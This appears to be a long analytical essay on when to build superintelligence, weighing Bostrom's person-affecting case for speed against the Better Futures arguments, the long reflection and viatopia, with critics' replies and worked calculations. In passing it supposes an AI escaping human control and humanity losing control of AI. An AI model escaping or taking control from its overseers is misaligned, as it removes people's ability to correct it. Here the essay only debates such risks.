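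The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him make a case for rushing ahead and, when challenged, say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. A reader on LessWrong, a forum on AI risk and related subjects where Bostrom also posted the paper, had the same worry and predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible, and said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex and more plausible ethics, and that philosophers can learn something by studying the parts separately.

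This defence is reasonable, since philosophers often work out the implications of views they do not hold. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that this holds only if future generations count for nothing. A reader who skips to the end could easily miss that condition.

Critics on the forum also attacked the view that only people now alive count. One asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Most people would call this a catastrophe, yet it takes nothing from the living that the model measures. Bostrom replied that governments do more for their present citizens than for all the people who might ever live, so a view that counts only the living is the better rough description of what they do. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not rate human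 extinction as uniquely bad when asked simply. These replies show that people give distant generations far less weight than an impartial utilitarian would, but not that they give them none, and even a small weight is enough to change the answer.

In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a wait of 9.4 years gives people now alive the most expected years of life, about 910, and leaves an 18.6% chance of extinction. Waiting ten years longer would reduce their expected years to about 820 but lower the chance of extinction to 6.5%. Anyone who would give up a tenth of a very long life to make human survival much more likely should prefer the later date. This calculation uses the death rate Bostrom assumes, 2.5% a year, and the sacrifice would be smaller at a more realistic rate.

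The same critic said that earlier generations, had they reasoned like this, would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. This is only partly fair. Under the model, a 1% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 14 expected years, which is less than 40, so the bet would not be worth taking. But a 5% chance is worth 70 expected years, so that bet would be worth taking, and we can be glad that no one in the past could make it for everyone.

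Some objections concern the definition of doom in the model. Bostrom defines it as human extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people who die at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore gives the same life expectancy as certain death for 97% of people and very long lives for the other 3%. A reader on LessWrong argued that almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and that the first is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on humanity. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.

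The definition also leaves out fates worse than death. Several readers worried that the people who control superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom notes that an AI might escape human control without killing everyone, so people could accept a risk of losing control above 97%. The paper does not estimate how likely either possibility is.

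Haggstrom's deepest objection is about consent. He thinks most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it may well be right. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban on superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

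A related criticism on LessWrong was that the surgery comparison lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the odds can help her make it. He also expects the actual decision about superintelligence to be made by a process that is far from ideal, so he thinks it is useful to know what the various people affected should want. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison still fails because a surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse. Launching superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including the healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait, and she and a dying man would not agree on any date.

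Another objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to save people now alive. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for decades. Critics complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. They also asked why he left out cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but that anti-ageing research has been slow and very few people choose cryonics, even though he thinks there is a decent chance that it already works.

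The critics have a point, because even a modest medical advance would justify a longer wait. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait for someone facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to more than six years. Anyone who favours speed for the sake of the living therefore has an equally good reason to fund research on ageing, which carries no risk of extinction.

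### A distant future that living people might reach

In 2003, nobody alive could count on seeing the future Bostrom described, with civilisations around trillions of stars. Someone who cared only about the living could leave it out of their plans. AI changes this because it could bring radical medical progress within a normal lifetime. Under the 2026 paper's assumptions, about half of the people who live through a successful launch would still be alive a thousand years later.

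This gives the living a reason to hurry, but it also gives them a personal stake in what the long-run future is like. In Bostrom's models, the quality of life after the launch is the same whatever the launch date. Suppose instead that ten more years of preparation left the risk of extinction unchanged but led to fairer institutions or a wiser choice of which values to lock in. Even at the high death rate he assumes, the delay would be worth it for the average living person if it made life afterwards about 28% better. At a death rate of 1% a year, an improvement of about 11% would be enough.

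## How far a good future may fall short of the best

Bostrom's advice to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome makes most sense if all acceptable futures are about equally good. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, MacAskill and his co-authors argue that these futures differ enormously in value. Humanity could survive the AI transition, become rich and live in peace, and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

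### What survival alone is worth

MacAskill puts our chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the expected value of the future, if we do survive, below 10% of the best. The "best" is a future so good that there is only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing as well. Extinction counts as a failure to survive, and so does any future worth less than 0.1% of the best, such as one that a hostile AI fills with worthless things.

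At exactly 80% and 10%, the figures used in the simple accounting, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. It could rise in several ways:

| | Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best future, if we survive | 80% | 100% | 80% |

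Removing every risk of catastrophe would add two percentage points, and so would raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5%. Closing the whole gap between the expected future and the best one would add 72 points, 36 times as much.

That ratio depends heavily on the two estimates. It is only 1.9 if the chance of surviving is 65% and a surviving future is worth 50% of the best, but almost 10,000 if the figures are 99% and 1%. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters give some support to MacAskill's first estimate. The second rests on philosophical argument, and small changes in that argument can change the estimate a lot.

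Safety may also be worth less than these figures suggest, because catastrophes are most likely in worlds that have other serious problems. A supplement from Forethought, by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%, as before. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% of the best on average, rather than 10%. A fivefold reduction would cut Bostrom's break-even delay from ten million years to roughly two million, which makes no practical difference to his case for waiting a few decades, though it matters more in choosing between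 a safer future and a better one.

### Catastrophes that nobody notices

An estimate as low as 10% needs defending, because a rich, free and peaceful world sounds close to the best we could hope for. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) begins its defence with the past. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished prisoners with great cruelty. These wrongs came from people's moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, and even the victims often did not see them as wrong.

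The paper argues that we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. People who give animals no moral weight often see some other catastrophe. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and someone who cares about the global poor can point to the millions of children who die from preventable diseases. These people cannot all be right, but on each of their views, the world has lost much of its potential value while most people carry on as normal.

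More wealth and better technology might solve these problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This future is attractive, but it could still have serious flaws.

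A good future could fall short of the best because it is too small. If additional happy lives make the world better, a society that stays near one star loses almost all the value it could have had, even though nobody who lives there is worse off for it. If what matters is instead how well each person lives, the mistake could be to create a much larger population with worse lives.

People could also make mistakes about digital minds, and no policy towards them is safe on every reasonable moral view. If the law treats them as property, their owners might give them far worse lives than they could have had, even if none of them suffers. If the law gives them the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

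Philosophers also disagree about whether a life goes well because of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or things such as knowledge and friendship. The answer makes little practical difference today, since money, health and education help on all three accounts. It would matter far more to people who could design new minds. If they filled the galaxy with blissful minds that knew nothing and loved nobody, the result would be extremely good on the first account but would miss nearly all the possible value on the third.

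Even simple impatience could do great harm. Rulers who discount the future by 2% a year would accept a benefit next year even if it caused a loss half as large every year, forever, starting in two centuries.

### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that multiplying a society's strengths and weaknesses may be a more accurate way to judge it than averaging them, though averaging is the natural approach. A vast civilisation is worth little if its inhabitants feel nothing, and a world of happy, free people may be worth much less if they are all copies of one person. If six aspects of a society score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on a scale from zero to one, their average is 0.78, but the single score of 0.03 reduces their product to about 0.02.

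To extend this to many possible futures, let each of N factors take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Each factor is one half on average. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the average future is worth

(1/2)ᴺ

of the maximum. That is 1/32, or about 3%, for five factors, and 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, for ten.

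| Value as a share of the maximum | Five factors | Ten factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average future | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Median future | 0.9% | 0.006% |
| Future that one in four would beat | 3.4% | 0.04% |
| Future that one in ten thousand would beat | 64% | 11% |

The last row matters because MacAskill uses "the best" to mean a one-in-ten-thousand future, and even that falls well short of a perfect score on every factor. The average future is worth about 5% as much as that future with five factors and 0.9% as much with ten. The 0.9% is still very low, but it is about nine times the raw product.

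The factors are unlikely to be independent. People who think carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too. In the extreme case where all the factors always have the same score, the average future is worth one sixth of the maximum with five factors, and one eleventh with ten. With five factors, the chance of getting more than half the maximum rises from about 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 8, because good scores now occur together, even though no factor has improved on average. Real societies presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, so the model gives a reason to expect a large gap but little indication of its size.

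Carl Shulman raised a different problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill and Moorhouse had posted a summary of their essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). Shulman argued that if value depends on a great many factors, perfecting one of them may double the value of the future but still leave it almost worthless, because people will get many others wrong. Much more is at stake in worlds where people would tend to get things right anyway, through better reasoning and bargaining. In those worlds, the most valuable thing to do is to prevent a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, that would interrupt this progress. MacAskill replied that this might be true if there were a hundred factors but not if there were five, and that people could improve several at once. His reply is fair, but nobody knows how many factors there are. If Shulman is right, the case for better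 futures leads back to a priority close to Bostrom's, which is to avoid catastrophe.

People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers regularly build aircraft because they are trying to.

### Which theories of value make the target narrow

The gap also depends on whether more of a good thing keeps making the future better. To compare theories on this point, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. If a future is worth 10% of the best, having it for certain is as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would much rather have the common-sense utopia than that gamble, which implies that they value it at well above 10% of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this intuition is mistaken.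 They add that even if a gamble is better in this sense, it may be wrong to impose it on other people.

On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good the world can be. The most plausible version is linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is an example. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the available value.

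Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, just as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If so, a civilisation that settled every galaxy could still miss most of the possible value if it used those galaxies in the wrong way. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports are thin evidence about minds that nobody has yet built, but if such minds could have experiences far beyond ours, filling a galaxy with people like us would be a poor use of its resources.

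On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. Reachable space has about 10²² stars, so if the utopia is worth about one star's share of a near-best future's value, the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷.

One way to avoid this is to adopt a *bounded* view, on which the value of the world can approach some limit but never pass it. Whether this helps depends heavily on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is linear in practice over the range humanity can affect, and the target is as narrow as before.

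If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the first good future can be nearly as good as the best. A simple formula, which is not from the essay, shows how:

value = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of star systems full of flourishing life, and k is the number at which value reaches half its limit. The table gives the value of two futures as shares of the best one, in which all 10²² star systems are full of flourishing life.

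| k | Common-sense utopia around one star | Flourishing throughout the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a star system | 80% | almost 100% |
| A billion star systems | one billionth | 99% |
| 10³⁰ star systems | one part in 10²² | one part in 10¹¹ |

In the first row, settling the rest of the universe adds only a quarter to the value humanity already has around one star. In the last row, the limit is so high that the view is practically linear.

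Even with a low limit, the target can be narrow if suffering counts separately. A view of this kind applies the limit to all the good things in the world and again to all the bad things, then subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose humanity settles every star and everything goes well except in one star system, which is as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. The bad is only one part in 10²² of the whole. But with the formula's lowest k, the good is worth almost 100% of the limit and the bad is worth 80%, which leaves about 20%.

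One can avoid this by subtracting all the bad from all the good first and applying the limit only to the remainder. The first good future can then be nearly as good as the best even if it contains some suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view makes tiny differences matter too much. If a million galaxies of misery cancel out the happiness elsewhere, the whole is worth nothing, but adding a utopia around a single star makes it mostly great. A reader of their summary suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy planet would barely change the result. MacAskill replied that philosophers already knew of this view, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive, because nothing comparable limits how bad the future could be.

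These objections show that the easier views have strange implications. But the linear view does too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention proofs that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. The preference for a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a tiny chance of something better is about as firm as any intuition they use against the bounded views. They give good reasons to take seriously a large gap between a good future and the best one, but not to rule out a small gap.

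### Being unsure which theory is right

Someone who cannot decide between these theories might take an average. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her confidence equally between one unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the gap is fairly small.

This average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. That is like averaging prices in three currencies without knowing the exchange rates. The paper objects with an example from the 1920s, when astronomers found that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who used this method then would have had to cut the weight they gave the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be odd to give up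 a theory of value because the universe turned out to have more room for value.

The choice of exchange rate between views can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious policy gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A more ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. With the simple average, the ambitious policy is far worse than extinction. If we scale the views so that outcomes vary equally in value on each, the cautious policy is slightly better. If we match the views in pairs, using the cases on which they agree, the ambitious policy is much better.

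Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer the last two methods, which give the unbounded view more influence and make the gap large again. They are right not to draw strong conclusions from this. The gap is large partly because these methods give more weight to the view with the most at stake, which is what made the linear view seem absurd.

### Futures that are worse than nothing

The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a future with negative value, even though the future could turn out that way. For example, leaving space empty would be better than filling it with suffering minds. Allowing negative scores doesn't work well either, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a society that is cruel in two ways would count as good.

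A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026 asked why the essays assume that the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or should be ignored. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but suspects that making good futures better is generally more important. His reasons are that people will miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and that reliable ways to prevent vast suffering are hard to find. He says he is far from certain of this.

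The omission can change priorities. An average value of 10% of the best could come from a 95% chance of a future worth 20% and a 5% chance of one worth −180%. Turning the bad future into an empty one, worth zero, would raise the average to 19%. Getting the same gain from the good future would mean raising its value from 20% to about 29%. If the average were below zero, survival would make things worse in expectation, and the comparison between surviving and flourishing would no longer make sense.

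### Whose best future?

People who disagree about what is good will also disagree about which future is best, and some philosophers doubt that there are objective facts about value to settle the matter. MacAskill replies that the argument does not need such facts. Someone who rejects them can ask instead how far the future will fall short of what she would want after ideal reflection. This works for one person, but people who would reach different conclusions would have different best futures, and a change that brings the world nearer to one person's best could take it further from another's.

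A harder problem is that some futures may be impossible to compare. Of a quiet civilisation devoted to art and a huge one devoted to discovery, neither might be better, yet they might not be exactly equal either. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that any two futures can be compared, which they admit is a very substantial assumption. Without it, "10% of the best" may have no definite meaning, though a world of slavery would still be worse than either civilisation.

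Treating a one-in-ten-thousand future as the best is also a convention. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked what happens if most of the possible value is in even rarer futures. In that case, measuring the gap from the one-in-ten-thousand future understates how much we could miss.

### Whether anyone can improve the future

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to the whole approach is that even a 90% gap is no reason to act if nobody can narrow it. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone can. People already want to avoid dying, so someone who shows them a danger can expect help. By Forethought's estimate, Americans would collectively pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Few people feel as strongly about how a distant civilisation uses its galaxies, and some would oppose a better future if it meant giving up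 cheap digital labour. A single company can also fund safety research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas rights for digital minds or rules for dividing up space would need laws, often international ones.

MacAskill and Trammell answer that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago. A few people did the basic research and founded organisations, and now there are dozens of places where others can help. This shows that a field can grow quickly, but not that it has made the world safer. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival and receives 10 to 100 times less attention, so the two differences roughly cancel out. They also estimate that about 100 times as much value is at stake in flourishing, which would put it far ahead. But they are least sure about tractability, and MacAskill gives this doubt as his reason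 for claiming only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

A commenter in the discussion thread asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, when people could steadily improve society instead. Under the argument's definition of value, steady improvement is valuable even if it stops short of the target, because going from 10% to 20% of the best is worth as much as going from 90% to 100%.

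### What the gap implies for the price of delay

The gap between a good future and the best one limits how much it could be worth waiting for a better future. In the simple accounting, F is the value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the best future's value. If F is 10%, the best future would be ten times as good, but if F is 80%, it would be only a quarter better.

Suppose that some improvement, from whatever source, closed a tenth of the gap. The longest delay it could justify is the one at which the background hazard cancels out the gain:

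T = ln(F₁ ÷ F₀) ÷ −ln(1 − h)

where F₀ and F₁ are the values before and after the improvement and h is the yearly hazard. The calculation leaves the risk from AI unchanged and ignores the tiny loss of galaxies.

| Value of the first good future | Value with a tenth of the gap closed | Break-even delay at 0.1% hazard | Break-even delay at 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 640 years | 64 years |
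| 50% | 55% | 95 years | 9.5 years |
| 80% | 82% | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 95.5% | 5 years | 6 months |

Someone who thinks value has a low limit and someone with a linear view can therefore agree about every danger and still disagree about whether to accept a delay of 50 years. An uncertain improvement justifies a shorter delay than a certain one. If F is 10%, the break-even delay at the lower hazard is 640 years when a tenth of the gap is certain to be closed, but 86 years when there is only a one-in-ten chance of closing that tenth.

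These estimates of the gap between a good future and the best one apply on the impartial long-term view. On a person-affecting view, much of the gap disappears, because people alive now gain little from the existence of happy people in distant galaxies.

The same arithmetic applies if F falls during a delay. A fall from 10% to 9% would lose humanity as much expected value as about a century of background hazard at 0.1% a year. A fall from 80% to 79% would lose only as much as about 13 years of that hazard.

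## The case for waiting before lasting choices are made

Suppose humanity gets through the AI transition safely and could settle on a rich and peaceful future straight away. The strongest case for holding back has four premises:

1. A good future may be worth far less than the best one.
2. Nobody yet knows what the best future is.
3. AI could make early choices permanent.
4. On the impartial long-term view, waiting costs little.

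Moorhouse and MacAskill have argued for a large gap, and Bostrom's arithmetic from 2003 shows why waiting loses little. We assume for now that these choices would be permanent, since that depends on how lock-in would work in practice. The remaining premise, that we don't know which future is best, still needs a defence.

The four premises also omit the assumption that people will use the time to choose better, without which waiting is pointless. Someone could accept all four and still want to settle at once because she expects a thousand years of argument to leave humanity no wiser.

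### What we might get wrong

MacAskill's main evidence is past mistakes. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post by a member of Forethought's staff, applies the same idea to space. Settlers who left Earth a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and settlers who left today might take factory farming.

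Philosophers also disagree about what would be best, and a lot depends on who is right. Imagine a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, this world is worth a trillion. A critical-level view first subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare, so a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above that threshold. If the threshold is 2, the same world is worth minus a trillion. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that the best future according to one theory can be terrible according to another.

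All this shows that people make terrible mistakes, but not that reflection would correct them. The post argues that anyone who doubts the value of more reflection should want less than we do now, since we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount. This argument is too hasty, because a person can reasonably think that ten more years of thought would help a great deal and that the following ten thousand would hardly help at all.

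### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. We first reach *existential security*, where existential risk is low and stays low. We then undertake the long reflection, and only after that we start to achieve our potential, perhaps by settling other galaxies.

MacAskill imagined ten billion people first fixing today's worst problems, such as poverty, and then spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable. During that time, they would commit to as little as possible, except for things that are useful on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence and empathy. He hoped they would find a goal that people with very different values could all support. If they could not, they might compromise, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another pursuing pure bliss.

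In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths for this period ranging from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. MacAskill compares the period to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours in an eighty-year life. Waiting that long would mean losing about two millionths of the galaxies we can reach.

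Catastrophe would be a much larger loss, so security has to come first. The table shows the chance of surviving waits of different lengths. The top row uses an annual risk of 0.08%, the rate implied by Ord's estimates of every existential risk except AI.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
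| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a period of reflection raised the value of the future from 10% to 19% of the best possible, it would be worth doing only if humanity had at least a 53% chance of surviving it. At today's level of risk, the chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection is lower than that. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would be high enough only if the world became more than ten times safer.

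Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical problems of AI, thinks time and safety are not enough. His *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy, badly calibrated about how bad they are, easy to manipulate and heavily driven by status, and that they would have to correct these flaws before anyone could trust their conclusions. Ord replied that he sees this correction as part of the same project. But Dai also doubts that security can come first, because people with these flaws could derail the reflection early or end it out of collective overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he concedes that it is a simplification to say people would remove every danger before they start to reflect.

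### Ending the acute danger first

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has proposed a similar order of events for the people who build advanced AI. He thinks humanity must first end the period of acute risk, in which somebody could destroy the world with AI at any time. Ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would do this. Since there isn't one, he expects a small group will have to take some drastic step to stabilise the situation.

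The group should then decide as little as possible and leave the rest to some process that allows for moral growth. That process could be slow, because nobody would be about to destroy the world. Soares does not want the group to lock in its own values, its country's values or even the values of everyone alive today. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time. A worldwide vote that immediately settled everything would be a mistake for the same reason.

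Soares is hopeful about this last step, though he thinks humanity will most likely lose control of AI before reaching it. He argues that people competent enough to control such a system would probably also see why they should hand over the decision, and that most people would do worse by their own standards if they froze their current morals. The second argument is a good reason for the group to give up its power. The first argument is much weaker, because technical skill is little evidence that someone will surrender power, and a group strong enough to stabilise the world could probably keep control of it.

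### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of a *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He introduced the word in the essays Forethought published in 2025 and explained it more fully in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A society can prepare for a future it cannot yet describe, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

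MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians aim for a particular ideal society, but these ideals have usually looked terrible to later generations. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them no way to set priorities when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once.

His provisional list begins with features a society would want whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help people choose well: many futures should stay possible, people should be able and motivated to examine their values, and public debate should favour better arguments. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn.

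When superintelligence should arrive depends on how much weight each feature of viatopia gets. Faster AI would probably bring abundance and scientific knowledge sooner, while reducing risk and improving cooperation might take extra time. MacAskill uses the choice between speeding up and slowing down as an example of what protopianism cannot settle, but viatopia does not settle it either without those weights.

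He does give a formal threshold. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of reaching the best feasible future for certain. His illustrative figures put our society at 8%, based on an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future with an expected value of 10% of the best. If the chance of survival stayed at 80%, that 10% would have to rise to 62.5% to meet the threshold.

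In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the threshold in MacAskill's definition of viatopia. They imagine a small group with good morals that could end democracy and steer society indefinitely. Its coup has a 20% chance of producing a future worth 50% of the best one, while keeping democracy and markets would certainly lead to a future worth 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, but it is the only option that could produce a viatopia. MacAskill's definition doesn't require anyone to maximise the chance of viatopia, so he can prefer democracy and markets. But the example is a fair warning against pursuing viatopia no matter what it takes.

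### Three kinds of waiting

Supporters of waiting do not all want to postpone the same thing.

| What waits | What people have in the meantime | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Ordinary progress and narrower AI tools | Deaths and catastrophes that superintelligence might have prevented |
| Irreversible uses of it, such as settling space | Its medicine, wealth and advice | A few distant galaxies, and the effort of stopping anyone who wants to go early |
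| Only the final choice of values | All of the above, and perhaps settlements in space | The risk that early settlers or systems become impossible to redirect |

Ord favours delaying superintelligence. He says he always pictured the reflection as coming first, and thinks MacAskill did too. He thinks humanity doesn't have to take the risk of building superintelligence and could use narrower, safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. MacAskill's early interviews fit Ord's reading of him less well. In them, he described AI systems that already ran the economy and would supply people with moral arguments and even new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement or gave it up only gradually.

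*For A Deep Reflection* proposes delaying the settlement of space and using superintelligence for much of the reflection. AI might then make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. At a hazard of 0.08% a year, a five-year reflection would lose only 0.4% of the future's expected value. Raising the future's value from 10% of the best possible to just over 10.04% would justify the delay.

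It may be hard to get both this speed and human judgement. If people have to understand and accept the conclusions, the process can go only as fast as people learn and argue. If they don't, it comes close to telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it, which MacAskill called reckless. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the AI's conclusions were very different from anything humanity accepts. Somebody would then have to decide whether to force people to obey.

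The third kind of waiting allows expansion while people keep debating its purpose. One reader of the blog post preferred this, because long chains of moral reasoning can go badly wrong unless people test them against experience. But distance makes settlements hard to correct. A colony a thousand light years away would not hear of a change of mind on Earth for at least a thousand years.

These differences mean that a person can want AI early and the lasting choices late. Suppose a doctor wants superintelligence in ten years, for her patients' sake, but wants humanity to wait another century before making lasting choices. If superintelligence cut the background hazard from 0.08% to 0.001% a year, the chance of a catastrophe from other causes over the 110 years would be about 0.9%. If superintelligence were also delayed for all 110 years, the chance would be about 8.4%.

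In the simple accounting, T was the date of both the AI transition and the lasting choices. The doctor splits T into two dates. The safety of the transition depends on the earlier date, and the quality of the future depends mostly on the later one. Her plan fails if the two dates can't be separated. For example, the first company to build superintelligence might give it fixed goals and put it in charge of enforcing the law, which would make the lasting choice during the transition itself.

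### Who would make everyone wait

Hanson's main objection is that irreversible change is normal. Within a few decades, small choices by many people add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war and pandemics.

Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology. They want to hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people have judged the risks. This answers the charge that reflection would freeze society. Ord also doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, since philosophy made progress for three thousand years without one. But somebody would still have to stop every government and company on Earth from building superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years,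 which an informal debate can't do.

Goldstein and Salib think the long reflection also conflicts with economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale changes everything the debate is about. They suggest that free societies may already be in a long reflection, in which case they don't see what is new about the proposal. Ord largely agrees that it may already be under way, since he describes it as a continuation of the messy moral progress humanity has made through politics, religion and philosophy. Goldstein and Salib disagree with him about space, where they would hand out property rights, even on a first-come basis, and let trade move resources to better uses. Trade could correct an unfair first division, but it would do much less for digital minds whose owners were content to let them suffer.

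Competition could also end the wait early. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that whoever settles the galaxy first might gain so much that breaking the agreement to wait would be rational. People who expect someone to break it have little reason to keep it themselves. He also doubts that 500 generations would make sacrifices for people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Even if each generation had a 99% chance of keeping the agreement, the agreement would have only a 0.7% chance of lasting through all 500. Over a century, or five generations, the chance would be 95%. This makes the shorter AI-assisted versions far more believable than MacAskill's 10,000 years.

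Waiting also offers the least protection against the worst futures. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA quotes at length, writes about moral views that give priority to preventing such futures. People who hold these views are sometimes told to make sure humanity survives and trust later generations to decide wisely. Gloor answers that if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He sees a greater danger that events will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge. On this view, planning for a later period of reflection does not remove the need to prevent the worst futures now.

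### Whether people would agree in the end

Ord is optimistic because people have made moral progress for thousands of years, often in terrible conditions and with very few of them free to think about moral questions. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, he expects it to get there. This history is some evidence for his view, but any society will tend to see the changes that produced its own values as progress.

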